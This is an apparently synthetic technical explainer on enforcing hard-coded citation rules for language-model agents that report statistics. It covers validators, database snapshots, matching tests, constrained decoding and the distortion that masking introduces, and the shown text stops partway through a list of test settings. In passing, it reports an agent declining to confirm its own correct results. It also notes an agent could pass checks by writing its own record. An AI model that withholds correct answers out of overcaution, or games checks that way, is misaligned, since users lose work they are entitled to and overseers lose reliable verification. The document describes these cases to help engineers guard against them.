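# Hard-coded citation rules for language-model agents: how to enforce them and what they guarantee

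## What an enforced output rule is, and how it differs from an instruction

A hard-coded citation rule is a condition, written in ordinary program code, that every number a language-model agent reports must come from a named, fixed database. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model combined with software that can carry out actions, such as running a search or querying a database, before the answer goes out. Statistical offices, banks and companies with their own figures can use agents to answer questions in plain language, but they have reason to worry that an agent will give a number nobody published.

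An instruction is a request that the operator, whoever runs the agent for its users, writes into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's question. For example, the operator might ask the model to cite the database for every figure, and the model may or may not do so. An enforced output rule is a condition that the operator puts into the code that handles the model's output, so that a number that fails it is never presented to the user as verified. The output can't bypass this check, just as a web form can't be submitted while a required field is empty.

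When code enforces a citation rule, it can guarantee that the database entry behind a number exists and that the displayed number matches it, but it cannot guarantee that the entry answers the question or that the sentence around the number is true.

### Five records and a question

A database record is a single entry that contains an identifier, what was measured, for whom or where, when, the value and the unit. The five records below are fictional and few enough to check by eye.

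| Record | What it measures | Where | When | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Unemployment rate | Country A | 2024 | 5.7 | % |
| R2 | Unemployment rate | Country A | 2025 | 6.2 | % |
| R3 | Youth unemployment rate | Country A | 2025 | 14.8 | % |
| R4 | Unemployment rate | Country B | 2025 | 5.7 | % |
| R5 | Labour force | Country A | 2025 | 12.4 | million people |

Suppose a user asks what unemployment was in Country A in 2025 and how it changed. The right answer is 6.2%, up 0.5 percentage points. R2 supplies the 6.2%. The 0.5 stands in no record at all; it comes from subtracting R1 from R2. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. In relative terms the rate rose by almost 9%, and an answer that said "up 9%" would be sound arithmetic and would probably mislead most people who read it.)

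The remaining records are included because a model could easily mistake them for the right ones. R3 has the correct country and year but covers only young people. R4 is for another country but has the same value as R1, so finding "5.7" in the table does not show which record a number came from. R5 is the labour force (people in work or looking for it), which is the denominator of the unemployment rate.

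Real databases have far more of these neighbours. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a slide deck from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses the example of a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7. It lists twenty places where a user might look, from Eurostat to Bloomberg, and nearly a dozen measures the words could mean, including two versions of the US consumer price index.

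Databases also change, because statistical offices revise published figures. A rule therefore needs a snapshot, a dated copy that stays the same while the rule is in use. Without one, an agent could fail for giving a figure that was correct last month, or a checker could pass a number that the office has since withdrawn. Benchmarks need snapshots too. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), a benchmark of 30 requests for European figures, takes its correct answers from copies of seven Eurostat datasets dated 31 August 2026.

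### How a model arrives at a number

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This procedure does not include looking anything up. After the words "unemployment in Country A in 2025 was", the tokens for 6.2, 5.7 and 6.4 may all be likely, because all three are plausible unemployment rates.

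Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis* (2025) says that these tools are not calculators, but that many of them can now write and run code in response to a question. Code can handle the subtraction in the worked example, but it doesn't establish where the 6.2 came from.

Wrong numbers from this process tend to be plausible. In an example from Tebrake, the model gave a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The model's figure matches neither, but a reader without the publication open would have had little reason to doubt it.

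The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches outside text or data and places it in the prompt before the model answers. In an agent this often happens through a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request and ordinary code carries it out. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues describe one such call in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (2026), a pilot study from the US General Services Administration. A user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model finds a tool on its list whose description matches the question. The tool fetches data from CDC PLACES, a public-health dataset. The model fills in the year, the code for the dental measure, and "county" as the level of detail. A server turns those into a database query, the result goes into the prompt, and the model writes a reply.

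In the worked example, the request would be for Country A's unemployment rate in 2025, and it would return R2. Even with R2 in the prompt, the model still generates "6.2" token by token, as it would any other text. Models are good at this kind of copying. When Mendoza and colleagues pasted simulated database responses straight into the prompt, the models picked out the correct value essentially every time. But that success rate was measured on one set of questions and does not guarantee that the next answer will be correct.

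The output also needs references so that code can check it. A reference is a machine-readable pointer to one record, such as the label "R2" attached to the value 6.2. A phrase like "according to official data" doesn't work because a program can't follow it to a single value.

### What an instruction achieves

An instruction is text in the prompt. It changes how likely each output is, often by a lot, because developers train models to follow instructions, but it does not make any output impossible. A model told to "cite the database for every figure" can still give a number with no reference, cite a record R9 that does not exist, or cite record R2 for the figure 6.4 when R2 does not contain it.

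A test by IMF statisticians shows how far an instruction can fall short. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots often return figures that look reasonable but are wrong. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, which reproduces the test's design, the IMF team asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*. The team entered the prompt 25 times: ten in a single conversation, one in each of ten separate conversations, and five in a conversation with a copy of the publication loaded.

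| Condition | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The three percentages must be shares of something smaller than whole tables, most likely single growth rates, of which a full table has 56 (seven countries, eight years). If the team had marked each table as right or wrong as a whole, ten prompts could only give a multiple of 10% and five prompts a multiple of 20%, and none of the results is such a multiple. If the score does count growth rates, "34%" means that about a third of them were right, and we can't tell whether ChatGPT ever produced a fully correct table. Conversable Economist doesn't give the model version, so the numbers are also a poor guide to what the current ChatGPT would do.

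Accuracy was lowest with the publication loaded, though one would expect loading it to help. This gap is probably not worth explaining, because five prompts are few and prompts within one conversation are not independent trials. Each earlier table stays in the prompt, so the model can repeat its own mistakes. These doubts do not change the overall result that accuracy was low. Although the prompt named its source exactly, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about two to one or more under all three conditions.

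This was a test of prompting, however, with no code to check ChatGPT's figures against the *World Economic Outlook* before they reached the reader. The 34% gives a rough idea of how much an enforced rule might have had to catch, but it doesn't measure how well such a rule works.

Other trials had similar results. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) compares several chatbots' answers on British economic growth in the four quarters of 1973 with the official figures (4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%). Microsoft's Copilot got all four wrong by a few tenths of a point, then got all four right on a second run with the same prompt. ChatGPT was a tenth of a point off in two quarters and refused to answer when asked again. Perplexity gave different figures on every run, and Google's Gemini was correct. An operator who had tried the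 prompt only once, with Gemini or on Copilot's second run, would have concluded that the instruction worked.

Jaan Nellis, who ran that trial with Peter Furness, mainly blames search for the errors. Nellis says in Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* that the systems had picked up old web pages with outdated figures. So a model can follow an instruction to use a source, find a genuine one, and still give a wrong figure.

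An agent can follow the instruction "Cite a source" by citing a website whose contents are made up. Journal du Net's *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026) is a first-hand account by someone who built a website of 50,000 false statistics to observe how AI search engines would treat them. Seven months later, false statistics from the site had appeared in a bank's research note, an academic article and ChatGPT's answers. A rule that allows citations only from one named database excludes such a website, but the agent will still pass on any errors in that database.

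Mendoza and colleagues compared better instructions with better data access on two US government datasets, CDC PLACES and the federal spending records on USAspending. Rewriting the prompts brought ChatGPT to only 4.2% accuracy. The study reports that tools that query the data directly raised accuracy from 18% to 95%. The tests with tools ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, so comparing 4.2% with 95% overstates what the tools alone contributed. The improvement is still large, and an operator should add such tools before worrying about enforcement.

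But a tool call doesn't enforce a rule, because in that setup the model still wrote the final number and no code compared it with the record. The remaining 5% therefore reached the user looking like the rest. The same study describes how a link can make this worse. A user who sees that the answer's sources lead to the CDC PLACES website assumes the figure is official, even though the model queried the data wrongly or attributed to PLACES a number it never contained.

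Chatbots are getting better, and some of these results will look dated soon. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots daily for ten weeks. It found reliable answers to many of them, but also outdated figures presented as current and some answers that changed from one day to the next. The case for an enforced rule depends little on how often the model is wrong. If one figure in a hundred is wrong and nothing marks which, a reader who needs to rely on a particular figure still has to look it up.

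### What changes when code enforces the rule

A simple enforced rule for the five-record table might let a number through only if it carries a reference, the reference names a record in the snapshot, and the displayed value equals the value in that record. Suppose the model's draft gives unemployment in Country A as 6.4% and cites R2. The code fetches R2, finds 6.2, and blocks the number. If the draft gives 6.2% and cites R9, the code finds no such record and blocks that too. It does so however confident the draft sounds, and even if the model would have got it right on another run.

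Suppose the draft says that unemployment in Country A was 5.7% in 2025 and cites R4, which is about Country B. The number passes because R4 exists and its value matches. The comparison does not test for misattribution, where the cited record does not support the statement, or misreading, where the record is the right one but the sentence misstates it.

The rule also changes what happens when data are missing. If R2 is removed from the snapshot and the user asks the question again, a model under an instruction may well admit that it has no figure, or it may supply a likely one. Under the enforced rule, a likely figure fails, and the user gets either no number or one plainly marked as unverified. Some users will find that less helpful, and an operator should expect complaints.

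There are three places where code can act:

- During generation, code can block every token that would break a required format or list, so that the model can write "R2" but has no way to write "R9"; engineers call this constrained decoding.
- Code can insert the value itself: the model writes only a reference and a renderer, the code that turns the model's output into what the user sees, prints 6.2 from the record, an approach close to that of the IMF's StatGPT, where the model writes a query and the statistical agency's own system returns the figure.
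- After the model has finished its draft, a validator can read it, compare each number with its record, and accept, reject or mark the result.

An operator can combine them, and in each case the check has to cover every route to the user. If the chat window shows only checked numbers but the agent can also send an email that bypasses the check, the rule does not hold for the email. The code also needs a more exact rule than "cite the database". Someone has to decide whether "about 6%" agrees with R2, whether the year 2025 needs a record, and what to do with the 0.5, which is correct but appears in no record.

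## Writing the rule: what it covers and what counts as a match

The decisions that turn "cite the database" into an exact rule look clerical, but each one stops some errors and lets others through.

### Which numbers the rule covers

The rule could start with anything written in digits, but that would catch some things nobody wants checked, such as the 2 in "CO2", and miss much of what a reader would call a number. Each row below gives a false statement about the five records. That statement would pass if the operator left one kind of expression out of the rule.

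| Left out of the rule | False statement that gets through |
|---|---|
| Number words | "Unemployment in Country A was seven percent in 2025." |
| Years and dates | "Unemployment in Country A was 6.2% in 2024." |
| Small whole numbers | "Unemployment rose by 3 points." |
| Ranges | "Unemployment was between 7 and 9%." |
| Words for change | "Unemployment doubled." |
| Values in charts | A bar for 2025 drawn at a height of 8.2 |

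Years need a separate check, because a year in an answer usually identifies a record rather than giving a value. Code can compare the year with the record's "when" field. Code can check "doubled" by dividing one cited record's value by another's, or the operator can ban the word.

Working systems check different sets of numbers. The checker in *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), built for explanations of credit-card recommendations, accepts 0, 1, 2 and 3 without looking them up. That is reasonable in prose full of phrases like "two cards", but it would also accept the false "3 points" above. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes an assistant on the website of the Mexican state of Tlaxcala whose number rule covers only fees and periods of validity. Mexican law makes officials liable for misinforming citizens about fees, which is a reason for the narrow scope,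 but the rule would not catch a wrong phone number.

A rule that covers only part of a document can block a number in one place and leave it visible in another. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The accompanying code checks the numbers in tables and blanks any it can't trace to a measurement, but it doesn't check the prose. In one of the agent's papers, the code blanked a standard deviation in the table, but the text still gave the value as 0.0002.

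The code also has to find the numbers. VERITYGATE has the model list the numbers it used and checks only that list, so a number the model leaves off goes unchecked. It's safer to scan the prose itself and treat every number without a reference as unlinked. But scanners have bugs too. The one that Ma and colleagues used misread thousands separators, turning 13,365,000 into "13,---,000", and wrongly blanked 24 such values in a single paper before they fixed it.

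### What a record must contain

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for marking checked numbers as verified, adds metadata, such as the dataset's version, to the fields in the five-record table. The unit is easy to lose. Solatorio's sample code keeps each record's country, date, value and indicator code, and the unit appears only in the indicator's name, "GDP growth (annual %)". A comparison that checks only the value can't distinguish 12.4 million people from 12.4%.

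*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) reports this problem in a framework for financial agents. In two trials, the agent had to price options with a tool that returned theta, the rate at which an option loses value over time, as a daily figure. Both of the agent's reports gave the correct number but described it as annual. To catch this error, the record must include the unit, and the validator must compare it with the words around the number.

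Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn in Data Stewards, a website on data governance, that gaps in metadata can lead a system to the wrong series, unit or time frame. An operator can test for gaps by checking whether two records could have the same description and different values. If R3's description lacked the word "youth", it would be the same as R2's, and code could not determine which record a sentence about unemployment should cite.

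### Snapshots, write access and signatures

Official figures change after publication, even for years long past. Jaan Nellis traced the chatbots' errors about British growth in 1973 mainly to old web pages with outdated figures. Without a snapshot, an auditor who later reviews a failed answer can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or the database has since changed.

Wu and colleagues handle a similar problem in investment portfolios by never changing a saved portfolio record. Refreshing it creates a new record with its own identifier. If the agent requests an identifier that doesn't exist, it gets an error rather than the current holdings. If the five records worked the same way, revising R2 from 6.2 to 6.3 would create a new snapshot, and old answers would still point to the old one. The operator can also store a hash of each snapshot, a short string computed from its contents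 that changes if anyone alters them.

Snapshots go stale, so an answer should show the snapshot's date. How long a snapshot stays usable depends on the data. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant for company filings and share prices in which a share price expires after 60 seconds. An annual unemployment rate can stay usable for months.

The agent must not be able to write to the database. Otherwise, the model could save 6.4 as a new record R9 and then cite R9, and every check would pass. This could happen without any attempt to cheat, since agents routinely save notes and intermediate results. Wu and colleagues therefore don't count a file as evidence if the model has written or edited it, even when its contents match the calculation engine's output.

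Solatorio suggests, as an optional extra, that a statistical office sign each record with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record hasn't changed since. This protects against tampering between the office and the validator, including by someone who can edit the operator's copy. It doesn't show that the figure is right, or that it is current, since the signature on an old figure stays valid after the office revises it. An operator who downloads data straight from the office can probably get most of this protection from strict write permissions and a hash. Signatures are more useful when records pass through several organisations.

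### When a displayed number matches its record

Solatorio gives four tests for a match. Let *x* be the displayed number after conversion to the record's unit, and *r* the value in the record.

- **Exact:** *x* = *r*.
- **Rounded:** round(*x*, *d*) = round(*r*, *d*), where *d* is a number of decimal places.
- **Scale alias:** *x* × *s* = *r* for some factor *s* on an approved list, such as a thousand.
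- **Tolerance with a qualifier:** |*x* − *r*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*r*|), where δ is a fixed margin and ρ a relative one, and the text includes an approved word such as "about".

The operator chooses which tests to permit, and a number passes if any permitted test succeeds. The loosest test therefore sets the standard.

All four compare the number with the record it cites, which is stricter than checking whether the number appears anywhere in the database. Wu and colleagues measured the difference with 24 claims about two simulated trading runs, eight of which gave one run's value as the other's. A lookup that ignored which run a value came from accepted all eight, while a check tied to the cited run rejected them all. Even in the five-record table, 5.7 belongs to both R1 and R4, and a database with millions of values will contain almost any short number.

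**Exact matching** can reject a correct figure because of how the database stores it. In Solatorio's demonstration, the record for Philippine growth in 2024 held 5.69201612823412, so the exact test flagged the model's 5.69%. VERITYGATE compares characters rather than quantities, so it rejected 2400.0 when the record had 2400.00. Storing figures as published and comparing them as decimal numbers avoids both problems.

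**Rounded matching** is flawed as printed because the formula rounds both the displayed value *x* and the recorded value *r*. When rounding to the nearest whole number, it matches a displayed 6.4 to a record of 5.7, since both become 6. A better test is *x* = round(*r*, *d*), where *d* is the number of decimals displayed. This test still accepts "6" for 5.7 but rejects "6.4", because 5.7 to one decimal is 5.7.

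Whether "6" should pass at all is a separate choice. In the introduction, Solatorio uses 6% growth, where the official figure was 5.7%, as an example of the errors the protocol is meant to stop. Later in the paper, "6" passes for 5.7 under whole-number rounding. Each treatment makes sense under some policy, which is a good reason to set the policy for each indicator rather than once for the whole database. Solatorio proposes that data providers publish these policies with the data, for example exact equality for drug doses and one decimal for economic growth. The World Bank's software for the protocol lets developers declare a policy for each record.

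Rounding can hide or exaggerate a change when a sentence compares two figures. To the nearest whole number, R1's 5.7 and R2's 6.2 both become 6. An answer that unemployment "was unchanged at 6%" therefore passes, with a correct reference for each year, although the rate rose by half a percentage point, or 62,000 people in a labour force of 12.4 million. Rates of 5.4 and 5.6 round to 5 and 6, so a rise of 0.2 points looks like a full point. Requiring one decimal for unemployment rates fixes this case. A more general remedy is to calculate the change from the unrounded records and check words like "unchanged" and "rose" against the result.

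**Scale-alias matching** is meant to let "12.4 million" match a record stored as 12,400,000. But the formula doesn't require the word "million" or "thousand" to appear; only the tolerance test has a condition on wording. If the snapshot stored R5 as 12,400,000 people and the approved factors were a thousand and a million, both "12,400 people" and "12.4 people" would pass, because 12,400 × 1,000 and 12.4 × 1,000,000 both equal 12,400,000.

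Before comparing a number with the record, a validator has to look for a scale word next to the number and multiply by that word's factor only. If there is no scale word, the factor is 1. It must also multiply only once. If the conversion to the record's unit has already turned "12.4 thousand" into 12,400, multiplying by a thousand again would produce a false match.

**Tolerance** must be smaller than the differences readers care about. With δ at 0.1 and ρ at 10%, the margin around R2's 6.2 is 0.62, so "about 5.7%" passes for 2025 even though 5.7% was the rate a year earlier. "More than 6.4%" is also within the margin but is false, so approved words that imply a direction need a separate test. Ma and colleagues allow a 1% tolerance even without a qualifier, which for a value of 13,365,000 accepts any number within 133,650 of it.

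### Numbers that appear in no record

The rise of 0.5 points in the worked example matches none of the five records. If the rule lets calculated numbers through unchecked, any invented figure can pass as a calculation. If the rule forbids them, the answer can give only 5.7% and 6.2%, and the user has to do the subtraction. Forbidding them is safe, and one subtraction is little work for the user, but the ban also rules out most of what people want from an analyst.

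The remaining option is to have code do the calculation. The model names the records and the operation, here R2 − R1, and a function returns the result. Vibe-Trading applies a similar rule to its reports, requiring that the stated expression produce the reported number and that every input itself be accepted evidence. Solatorio leaves calculated values to future work.

Weak models need help with arithmetic. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave 100 financial calculations to Mistral-7B, a small open model, which got 29% right. Python got 100%, but it also produced the answer key. OpenAI's gpt-5 got 98% on 50 of the problems. With a strong model, the better argument for code is that it provides a named expression that can be checked, unlike a bare "0.5".

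A calculation can still be correct but use the wrong records. R2 − R4 also equals 0.5, but it is the gap between two countries. A function for change over time should therefore require both records to have the same measure, place and unit but different years. It should also attach the right unit to its result, here percentage points rather than percent, and round only after subtracting, because subtracting the rounded figures would give zero.

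### What happens when a number fails

The code can remove the number that failed the check, send the draft back to the model, show the number with a warning, or decline to answer. Each option either reduces coverage or takes more of the reader's attention.

When the rule removes text, it should remove the whole sentence, because a partly deleted sentence may be useless or misleading. VERITYGATE drops every claim that fails verification and shows the rest. After one retry, 1.3% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24.7% of answers from the much smaller GPT-4o-mini had no verified claims left.

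Retrying gives the model its draft back with a list of errors. Gupta's results show why an operator should count what reaches the user as well as the pass rate:

| Model | Claims that pass, before and after one retry | Verified claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7%, 28.0% | 1.60, 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1%, 41.3% | 4.29, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1%, 54.3% | 7.15, 6.67 |

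For Llama and Sonnet, the share of claims that passed rose a little, though Llama's rise could be due to chance, and users received fewer passing claims. A second retry with Sonnet brought no clear gain. Most failing claims broke a separate rule about which type of evidence each type of claim must cite, so the low pass rates don't measure how often numbers were wrong. Sonnet's first drafts had no number errors.

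A retry can also pass validation with a wrong citation, which the pass rate won't reveal. Suppose a draft gives unemployment in Country A in 2025 as 5.7% and cites R2, and the validator rejects it because R2 gives 6.2%. The model can correct the number to 6.2%, or it can keep 5.7% and cite R4, which gives that figure for Country B. If the validator compares only values, both changes pass. It should therefore flag any retry that changes only the reference for further checking.

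A warning keeps the number on screen. In Solatorio's protocol, for example, anything that hasn't passed the check appears without a verification mark or with a visible flag. This doesn't reduce coverage, but the reader has to decide what to do with the number. A warning is therefore more suitable for analysts who can look up the number than for members of the public who can't.

Declining is the cautious choice, but an agent can be too cautious. In the four trials Wu and colleagues ran, the agent calculated and saved correct results every time. It released a complete answer in one trial, released answers with unsupported figures removed in two, and declined to confirm its correct results in the fourth. Four trials give little evidence of how often this happens, but an operator should measure it.

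Asking the user to narrow the question is a milder form of declining, and it can also reduce coverage. Cruz Degante reports that the Tlaxcala assistant settled 51.5% of 200 test questions in the first turn, and could have reached 93% if every user had followed its clarifying menus to the end. In live use, 53.33% of people left when they saw a menu. If the same share is lost from the remaining 41.5 points, coverage falls to 70.87%. This estimate combines test questions with the behaviour of real users, but the loss is too large to leave out of a coverage figure.

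Fixed text can recover some of the lost answers. FinVeriQA allows one retry and then fills a template with values that code has calculated. For the worked example, the result might be "Unemployment rate, Country A, 2025: 6.2%", which is plain but answers the question. Where staff are available, a failed number can go to a person. *FinReporting* (2026), a system for company accounts, keeps a value, repairs it from evidence in the filing or sends it for review. If the validator crashes or runs out of time, the number should count as failed.

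### Declaring the rule in a query

Ordinary databases have long had integrity constraints, conditions such as "every order belongs to an existing customer" that the database software enforces whenever data change. Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose the same for the output of language models that work inside database queries. The user states a condition in the query, and the system decides how to check it. Their running example is a hospital query that extracts lab results from patient records, summarises each patient's history and picks out patients who probably have sepsis. Three of their constraint types bear on citation rules:

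- A grounding constraint requires the output to come from the source. For extracted text, code checks that the source contains it exactly. For a summary, a model judges whether it agrees with the source.
- A soundness constraint requires the reasoning behind a result to hold up, such as the reasons for flagging a patient. A language model judges this.
- An exclusion constraint bans certain content. Code can enforce it for a fixed phrase or pattern, and a language model has to judge it for a topic.

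Only the versions checked by code count as enforced rules here, because a model acting as judge can be wrong. Lee and colleagues call code-checked constraints completely reliable. Code does reliably check the condition as written, but that condition may be too weak. For example, checking that the source contains "5.7" would accept R4 as well as R1, so a citation rule also needs a condition that ties each number to its own record. An exclusion constraint could help with scope by banning digits outside a reference.

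Enforcement can be reactive, checking the complete output, or proactive, acting during generation, for example through constrained decoding. Proactive enforcement avoids generating drafts that would fail, but it works for fewer types of constraint than reactive enforcement, which can handle all of them. The user also sets how many times to retry and what happens if the last attempt fails: CONTINUE passes the faulty output along, IGNORE drops the affected row, and ABORT cancels the query. For a citation rule, CONTINUE is safe only if the display marks the number as unverified.

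This approach is attractive because it puts the condition, the number of retries and the action on failure in one place, where a colleague can review them. Lee and colleagues propose a design but report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how many errors such constraints would catch or how much they would slow a query.

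## Restricting what the model can write as it generates

Constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens as the model writes, reliably keeps nonexistent records out of an answer. It does much less to help the model pick the right record, and it can force the model to cite a record when none fits.

### How the mask works

Suppose a model has written "Unemployment in Country A was 6.2% in 2025 [R" and the next token will complete the reference. The probabilities below are invented.

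| Next token | Model's probability | In the snapshot? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.06 |

Code multiplies each of the model's probabilities by a mask, which is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. There is no record R9, so "9" drops to zero. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.85, and dividing each by 0.85 makes them add up to 1 again. In symbols,

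p′(t) = p(t) m(t) / Σ p(u) m(u),

where p(t) is the model's probability for token t, m(t) is the mask, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token as usual, and the next step gets a new mask.

For a fixed list of identifiers, code can build the mask from a prefix tree, which stores each shared beginning once and branches where the identifiers differ. If the table also had a record R12, the tree would permit only the tokens "2" and the closing bracket after "R1". At each step, the code checks only the branches from the current point instead of searching the whole list.

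A rule such as "a reference must follow every percentage" needs a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses a parser that reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next. This is hard to program because a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's units. For example, "R2]" may be one token or three, and the mask has to handle both. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in such software.

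An early example is GENRE, which De Cao and colleagues presented in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2021). It identifies the Wikipedia article that a phrase refers to by generating the article's title, and a prefix tree of titles prevents it from generating anything else. Menick and colleagues applied a similar constraint in GopherCite, a 2022 DeepMind system that backs up its answers with quotations. The constraint ensures that each quotation matches its source word for word. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant, so human raters also judged whether the quotations supported the answers.

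### What the providers promise

Masking requires access to the model's probabilities, which services such as OpenAI's did not give their customers in 2023. Providers now do the masking themselves. OpenAI's older JSON mode produced valid JSON (a common text format for labelled fields) but not necessarily the fields a developer wanted. Its newer feature, announced in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, produces output that matches a schema, the developer's description of the fields and their permitted values. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025, announced in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*.

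For a citation rule, the useful part of a schema is the list of permitted values. An operator can list R1 to R5 for a field called "record", and OpenAI promises in its current guide, *Structured outputs*, that the model won't produce a value outside the list. Both companies make exceptions for answers that hit the length limit and for safety refusals, so the operator's code still has to check how each answer ended.

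Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a smaller exception: Claude may change the capitalisation of a listed value without returning an error message. Two records should therefore never have identifiers that differ only in capitalisation.

The length of the list is a bigger problem. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema, and a statistical database can hold millions of records. The operator therefore has to search the database first and list only the records it returns. If the search misses R2, the model can't cite it, even if the question clearly requires it.

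A new list of labels for every question can also slow the answers. Anthropic compiles each schema into a grammar before first use and caches the grammar for 24 hours, but a changed schema has to be compiled again. An operator can probably avoid this by always listing the same labels, say 1 to 20, and having code assign them to each question's records. Citing a label that has no record assigned to it must then count as a failed citation.

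### When no record fits

Suppose a user asks about unemployment in Country A in 2023, which the table doesn't cover. The model has drafted "Unemployment in Country A was 5.7% in 2023" and must now add a reference.

| Option | Model's probability | If only identifiers are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No record fits | 0.90 | 0 |
| R1 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| R4 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| R2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The right choice is "no record fits", and the model gives it a probability of 0.90. If the mask permits only identifiers, it removes that choice, and rescaling makes every remaining option ten times as likely. R1's probability rises to 0.60. R1 and R4 both contain 5.7, so a validator that compares only values would also accept the citation nine times out of ten. The user would then see a figure marked as verified for a year with no data.

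The grammar therefore needs a "no record" option. OpenAI requires the model to fill in every field, but a field can accept null, meaning "nothing here". With null on the list, the probabilities stay as they were, so the model writes null nine times out of ten if the software samples at random, and every time if it picks the most likely option.

The order of the fields matters too. If the model writes the number first and then chooses "no record", a number such as 5.7% stays in the draft with no source linked to it. It's better to put the reference first and have code drop the number when the reference is null. OpenAI keeps the schema's order, but Anthropic moves optional fields to the end, so an operator using Claude should make every field required to keep the order.

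An operator who runs the model on their own machines can also log how much probability the mask removed. In this case it removed 90%, which is a good reason for someone to check the citation. The log won't reveal errors where the model is confident about the wrong record.

### When masking favours the wrong opening

A mask checks whether the text can still end in a valid way, but not how likely the model is to produce such an ending. This can distort what the model writes.

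Suppose the rule requires every figure to match the record cited for it, and a weak model is about to describe the change in Country A. The model assigns a much higher probability to the wrong opening than to the right one.

| Opening | Model's probability | Share of continuations that are valid | Chosen with masking | Chosen with true conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Unemployment fell" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 9% |
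| B: "Unemployment rose" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 91% |

After "fell", the model would nearly always write a figure that is in no record, such as 5.1%. After "rose", it would usually write 6.2% and cite R2. Both openings can still lead to a valid sentence, so the mask permits both, and the software picks "fell" 90% of the time. The mask then blocks 5.1% and every other unsupported figure until the model writes something like "Unemployment fell to 6.2% [R2]", which is false even though R2 exists and the figure matches it.

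True conditioning chooses among complete valid texts in proportion to their probability under the unconstrained model. That model writes opening A and then finishes with a valid text with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. For opening B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. True conditioning would therefore choose A with probability 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%. *AdapTrack* (2025) aims to preserve the ratios between valid texts, so that one twice as likely as another without the constraint stays twice as likely with it.

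*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simpler example. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so a model with no preference should produce 00000 one time in 17. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allows only zeros.

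Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to correct this. It weights each token t by p(t) × c(t), where c(t) is the probability that the model, writing freely after t, would produce a valid text. Ordinary masking in effect sets c(t) to 1 whenever a valid ending exists. In the example, the correct values of c(t) are 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B.

Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is rarely practical. The ASAp algorithm (Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates c by trial and error. It starts with c at 1, generates a text, lowers c for beginnings that led to invalid continuations, and repeats. ASAp is far too slow for an agent with a user waiting, because it can need thousands of samples before its estimates start to settle (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025).

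The operator could instead let the model write freely and discard invalid drafts, which gives the correct proportions without estimating c. In the example, 9.9% of drafts are valid, so each answer takes about ten drafts on average. A stricter rule could require hundreds. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra computation into training. The model generates text under the grammar and learns from a score for the whole output, which should teach it to avoid openings that lead to low-scoring outputs.

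A citation rule can avoid most of the distortion by masking only the reference. If each identifier is a single token, every permitted token completes the reference, so c is 1 for all of them and masking gives the correct proportions at that step. The model may still write "Unemployment fell", but masking won't have caused it to write a false sentence to satisfy the grammar.

### Constrained citations in practice

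Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested constrained citations to text. Their system, FullCite, has a model follow each claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word passage from that document. They compared three settings:

- In the baseline, an instruction asks for the citations and no code enforces them.
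- In the constrained setting, code tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a passage, and permits only tokens that fit. After a failure the model starts again, up to three times.
- In the post-hoc setting, code takes the finished text and replaces an inexact passage with the most similar one in the cited document.

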